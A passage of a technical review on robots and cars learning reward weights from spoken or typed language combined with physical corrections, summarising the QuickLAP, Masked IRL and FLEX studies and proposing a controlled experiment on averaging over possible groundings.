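In the pilot study, 12 expert users steered a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse and explained their corrections aloud. They first saw the path the arm should take, then gave three rounds of corrections to each of three learners, in random order. As in the simulations, both versions of QuickLAP had lower error than the learner that used corrections alone, and they differed little from each other.

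In the main study, 15 non-experts used a driving simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each person completed three blocks, each pairing one learner with one scene. Participants watched the driving they were supposed to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then watched the driving it had learned. They rated each learner on a seven-point scale and ranked all three at the end.

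| Measure | Corrections only | Language only | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understandability | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaborativity | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than learning from language only (p = .015) or corrections only (p = .040), and participants ranked it significantly higher than both. They found it more understandable and more collaborative than corrections alone. The differences in ease of use and predictability weren't significant, and all the ratings for both were low. Abi Nader and colleagues suspect this is because participants gave every learner feedback in the same way, by steering and talking at the same time.

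On the same three scenes, QuickLAP cut the average error for simulated drivers by 54%, from 0.45 with corrections only to 0.21. For real drivers, it cut the error by 21%. The language-only version declined the most between simulated and real drivers, going from as good as the full system to no better than ignoring the words.

The likely cause is that participants often said things like "move to the right lane," which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features. The nearest feature measures how well the car stays centred in whichever lane it is in. Abi Nader and colleagues say that QuickLAP relied more on the steering in such cases, which would explain why the full system did better than the language-only version. This does protect users, but the system hedges between language and steering rather than between the features a speaker might mean.

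In the study, one participant said "coin" instead of "cone," and QuickLAP still updated the right weight because the scene contained a cone and no coins. This was an easy case, since there was only one sensible candidate.

In the other incident, a participant said "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. According to Abi Nader and colleagues, QuickLAP balanced the two signals and avoided the wrong shift that learning from the steering alone would typically cause. How well this works depends heavily on the confidence score. If the obstacle is the cone and the mistaken steering lowers the cone feature by 0.4, learning from the steering alone would lower the cone's weight by 0.4. Suppose the language model proposes an increase of 2, the most the cap allows. With the same settings as in the earlier QuickLAP examples, the weight then rises by 0.8 at a confidence of 0.5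 but falls by 0.26 at a confidence of 0.2. The words outweigh the steering only if the confidence is above about 0.3. The prompt also includes the fact that the driver moved closer to the cone, which might well reduce the language model's confidence just when the words matter most.

### What the driving study leaves open

No arm in the user study kept a full mixture over groundings or committed to a single parse with full confidence. The learner closest to a strict single parse, which used corrections and a mask, was tested only in simulation. The language-only arm did not test speech alone, because its language model also received the driver's steering. Participants always steered while they spoke, so the study doesn't show how well the system would work for a passenger who can only talk.

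Every participant taught the car a behaviour they had just watched. This gave the researchers a right answer to measure against, but it meant participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or how much it mattered. Abi Nader and colleagues defend the choice for driving, where people mostly follow the same rules, and accept that it fits less well where goals differ from person to person. A passenger with their own preference would probably express it less clearly than someone describing a video.

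The comparison between learners was also noisy. Each participant used each learner in a different scene, and in the simulations QuickLAP's error was more than four times as high in the three-lane scene as in the cone-and-puddle scene. The researchers balanced the order, which should even out such differences on average. But with 15 people, a paired comparison needs a difference of about 0.78 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lack of significant differences in ease of use and predictability is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The paper also doesn't mention a correction for testing several measures at once, and some of its significant results might not survive one.

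Abi Nader and colleagues list two further gaps. They haven't formally tested contradictory inputs, so the "stay away" incident is still only an anecdote. They also haven't distorted the confidence scores to see how much the results depend on them. The second test is more relevant to ambiguous speech, because QuickLAP assumes that the language model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, and the evidence on current models gives some reason to doubt that.

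### The cost of a wrong mask

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the harm from misgrounding, because it trained the same learner once with a language model's masks and once with the correct ones. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and a preference combines conditions such as "close to the table, away from the laptop." The reward is a neural network that takes in 19 numbers describing the scene, such as the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand, so the mask marks which of these numbers are relevant rather than which of a few features are. During training, a penalty discourages the network from changing its reward when an irrelevant number changes.

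Hwang and colleagues tested all the methods on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the path that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one available. Regret was 59.4% lower with correct masks than with LC-RL, a comparison method that gives the network the words but no mask. With masks from GPT-4o, it was 44.8% lower than with LC-RL, so errors in those masks removed about a quarter of the improvement that correct masks gave.

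The effect of a doubtful mask also depends on how the system uses it. In simulation, Hwang and colleagues also tried setting every number marked irrelevant to zero. This beat LC-RL when the masks were correct but did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. They suggest that it discarded information the preference depended on, which more data couldn't recover. LC-RL's penalty was more robust because the demonstrations could outweigh it if the mask was wrong. This is the closest these studies come to comparing a single parse with a softer alternative, and the result favours the softer one. But the penalty is equally strong for every mask, however doubtful, so the experiment doesn't test whether probabilities over groundings would do better still.

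Hwang and colleagues also measured how vague instructions change the masks, using six simple preferences, each about one object. Software generated the ambiguous versions by leaving out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table").

| Instruction | Share of the marked numbers that were relevant | Share of the relevant numbers that the mask marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |
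| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the mask marked as relevant were irrelevant, so the model tends to include too much. With ambiguous instructions, almost half were irrelevant, and the mask also missed 9% of the relevant numbers.

For the clarified row, GPT-5 compared the person's demonstration with the shortest path and rewrote the instruction to explain the difference. It might turn "Stay away" into "Stay away from the table," for example. Clarifying made the masks more precise, but they left out slightly more of what was relevant, as usually happens when a model commits to one reading. Although GPT-5 was instructed to return every plausible reading, it returned only 1.12 on average. The list included the right reading 76.4% of the time, so a mixture built from it would have given the intended meaning zero probability in nearly a quarter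 of cases.

When GPT-5 returned more than one reading, Hwang and colleagues added each as a separate training example, a crude form of averaging that gives every reading the same weight. Masked IRL trained on clarified instructions picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than LC-RL trained on the ambiguous ones. But GPT-5's answers varied between runs, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds, so the result is somewhat inflated. The experiments are also weak evidence about ordinary users, because two experts gave all the demonstrations on the real arm.

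### Mistakes that people can see, and mistakes they can't

Real users also protect themselves by noticing errors and correcting them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a study of 12 people doing this, five of whom had little or no experience with robots. They watched a simulated robot arm carry a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, compared its path with the one they were supposed to teach, and typed a correction. They did this five times with each of three systems. FLEX can add, broaden and remove features, while ALGAE can only add them. MFE starts with a long list of features and removes the ones that seem irrelevant.

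One part of the questionnaire came close to asking about misgrounding, by asking whether the robot had changed its understanding of parts of the task that the person hadn't wanted to change. Participants rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE on this (p = .047), while its lead over MFE fell just short of significance (p = .074). They also thought FLEX understood their intentions better than ALGAE (p = .006) and MFE (p = .031) did. These p-values, unlike QuickLAP's, include a stated correction for multiple comparisons. FLEX also had the highest ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but not by a significant margin.

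The difference between the three systems in the study probably comes from whether people could take back an earlier correction, which they could do with FLEX but not with ALGAE. It can't come from weighing several possible meanings, because all three systems act on a single answer from the language model after each correction. The researchers later replayed the typed corrections together with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, while the other systems got worse as unwanted features accumulated.

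People can correct a robot's mistake only if they notice it. In one case from the paper's example sequence, the robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and a phone now lies in the same spot. The path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so the person is satisfied and says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The robot has no feature for phones, and nobody finds out until someone takes the laptop away. A mistake about which feature a remark referred to can stay hidden in the same way. If a car has learned to avoid puddles when the passenger meant cones, and the next few cones stand in puddles, its driving will look right. Ratings collected right after a correction would not reveal this mistake.

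An older experiment by Sumers and colleagues gives some idea of how much live repair helps. After recording human pairs playing their shape game, they recruited another 148 people to teach one of three artificial learners. The score is the percentage of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds. They also ran the same learners on the recorded conversations, in which the teacher had been responding to a human partner's mistakes.

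| Learner | Recorded teachers | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (single-parse update) | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human learners | not applicable | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner, which also lowers the weight of everything the teacher didn't mention, beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It came close to the human learners, even though they, unlike the software, could see their score after each round. A misread remark does more damage under the pragmatic rule, so the pragmatic learner's success suggests that misreadings were fairly rare in this game.

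All three learners scored higher with live teachers than on recorded conversations. The overall effect wasn't significant, but the advantage grew significantly over the rounds (p = .02), as one would expect if teachers were reacting to what the learner got wrong. The difference was largest for the neural network, the weakest learner on recorded conversations. A test that replays recorded remarks gives the speaker no chance to correct a misreading, so it may make averaging look more useful than it would be with a person in the car.

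### A test that would isolate averaging

None of these studies compares averaging over groundings with committing to one while keeping everything else the same. Sumers and colleagues tested a single-parse update on live teachers but did not compare it with an averaging learner. Abi Nader and colleagues tested a system that hedges but did not include a single-parse version. Settling the question would require five versions of the same car, with the same language model and the same features.

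The table shows how each version would respond in the running example after a grounding error. The passenger means the cone, but the language model assigns a probability of 60% to the puddle and 40% to the cone. Later the passenger says "keep clear of the cone," and every version interprets that correctly.

| Version | What it does with an ambiguous remark | Cone, puddle weights after "stay away from that" | After "keep clear of the cone" |
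|---|---|---|---|
| Single parse | Updates the most likely feature only | 0, 1.6 | 1.60, 1.60 |
| Soft mask | Moves each weight in proportion to its probability, with no link between them | 0.64, 0.96 | 1.78, 0.96 |
| Full marginalizing | Keeps both readings | 0.64, 0.96 | 1.75, 0.29 |
| Marginalizing with questions | Keeps both readings and asks if the answer is worth the cost | 1.6, 0 if it asks | 1.78, 0 if it asks |
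| Correct grounding | Uses what the passenger really meant | 1.6, 0 | 1.78, 0 |

After the first remark, the soft mask and full marginalizing have the same average weights, so the two cars would drive identically. The methods differ only after the second remark, when full marginalizing removes most of the credit it gave to the puddle. A study in which people make one remark per scene would find no difference, which might lead to the wrong conclusion that the simpler method is just as good. Participants therefore have to speak several times about overlapping sets of objects.

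The version with correct grounding gives an upper bound on performance. After each remark, participants could mark on a screen what they meant, with an option for "something else," to provide that grounding. They should do this in all five versions to keep the effort equal, but only one version would use the answers. The marks would also show how often the language model misreads people without any interference.

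**How many errors to inject.** Natural misreadings may be too rare to measure, so the experimenters should add their own at known rates, by swapping the probability of the intended feature with that of another. The size of the benefit depends strongly on that rate. Suppose there are two candidate features, the system gives its leading reading a probability $q$, and that reading is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time. The squared error in the weights after one remark, measured against what correct grounding would have given, is on average

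$$\frac{\text{error with averaging}}{\text{error with a single parse}} = \frac{(1-e)(1-q)^2 + e\,q^2}{e}$$

If the probabilities are calibrated, $q$ equals $1-e$ and the ratio simplifies to $1-e$. Averaging then removes 10% of the error when one remark in ten is misread, and 30% when three in ten are. If the system is 97% sure but wrong three times in ten, averaging removes only 6%. Later remarks should increase the benefit, as the table shows, but the first-remark figures suggest that the benefit would be hard to detect in a study with few misread remarks.

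Error rates of 0%, 10% and 30% would cover a useful range. At least one condition should use overconfident probabilities, since real language models tend to produce them. With ten ambiguous remarks per version, the 10% rate produces only one error per person, so the errors should fall on the same numbered remarks in every version to keep chance from favoring one of them.

The most direct measure of protection is how far the system moved the weights of features the participant didn't mean. After the second remark, the table gives this as 1.6 for the single parse and 0.29 for full marginalizing. The normalized error in QuickLAP's evaluation combines these mistakes with imprecision in the weight of the intended feature.

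Loss in behaviour matters more to the passenger. In the running example, a car that takes the close route because of a misreading loses 0.64. Researchers should measure this loss in new scenes where the features do not occur together, such as a cone on a dry road, because the mistake may not show up in the training scenes.

Researchers should also count how many corrections people gave before the car drove as they wanted, and how many questions the system asked. A system that asks ten questions to avoid two corrections hasn't made the journey easier, even if its weights are nearly perfect.

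The QuickLAP and FLEX studies showed participants the desired route, which makes it easy for them to describe the route rather than the reason for it. Experimenters could instead give participants the reasons, for example that people are working behind the cones and that the car is already covered in mud, and let them decide how to drive. The experimenters would still know the true weights approximately, and participants would have to find their own words.

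If each participant uses every version, a paired comparison needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) at the usual 5% threshold. At least three comparisons are of interest: averaging against a single parse, full marginalizing against the soft mask, and marginalizing with and without questions. Dividing the 5% threshold among the three raises the number to about 45. A sensible target would be 50, because with five versions, every version can follow every other equally often only if the number of participants is a multiple of ten. Detecting a smaller effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 90 people even for a single comparison, and the first-remark calculation suggests that the effect might be that small if misreadings are rare.

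The condition without injected errors is as important as the others, because averaging makes the car respond more weakly when the most likely reading is right. If averaging lowers the error by the same amount at every rate of injected errors, the benefit probably comes from taking smaller steps, which an engineer could get by raising the noise variance. If averaging protects against misgrounding, its advantage should grow as that rate rises.
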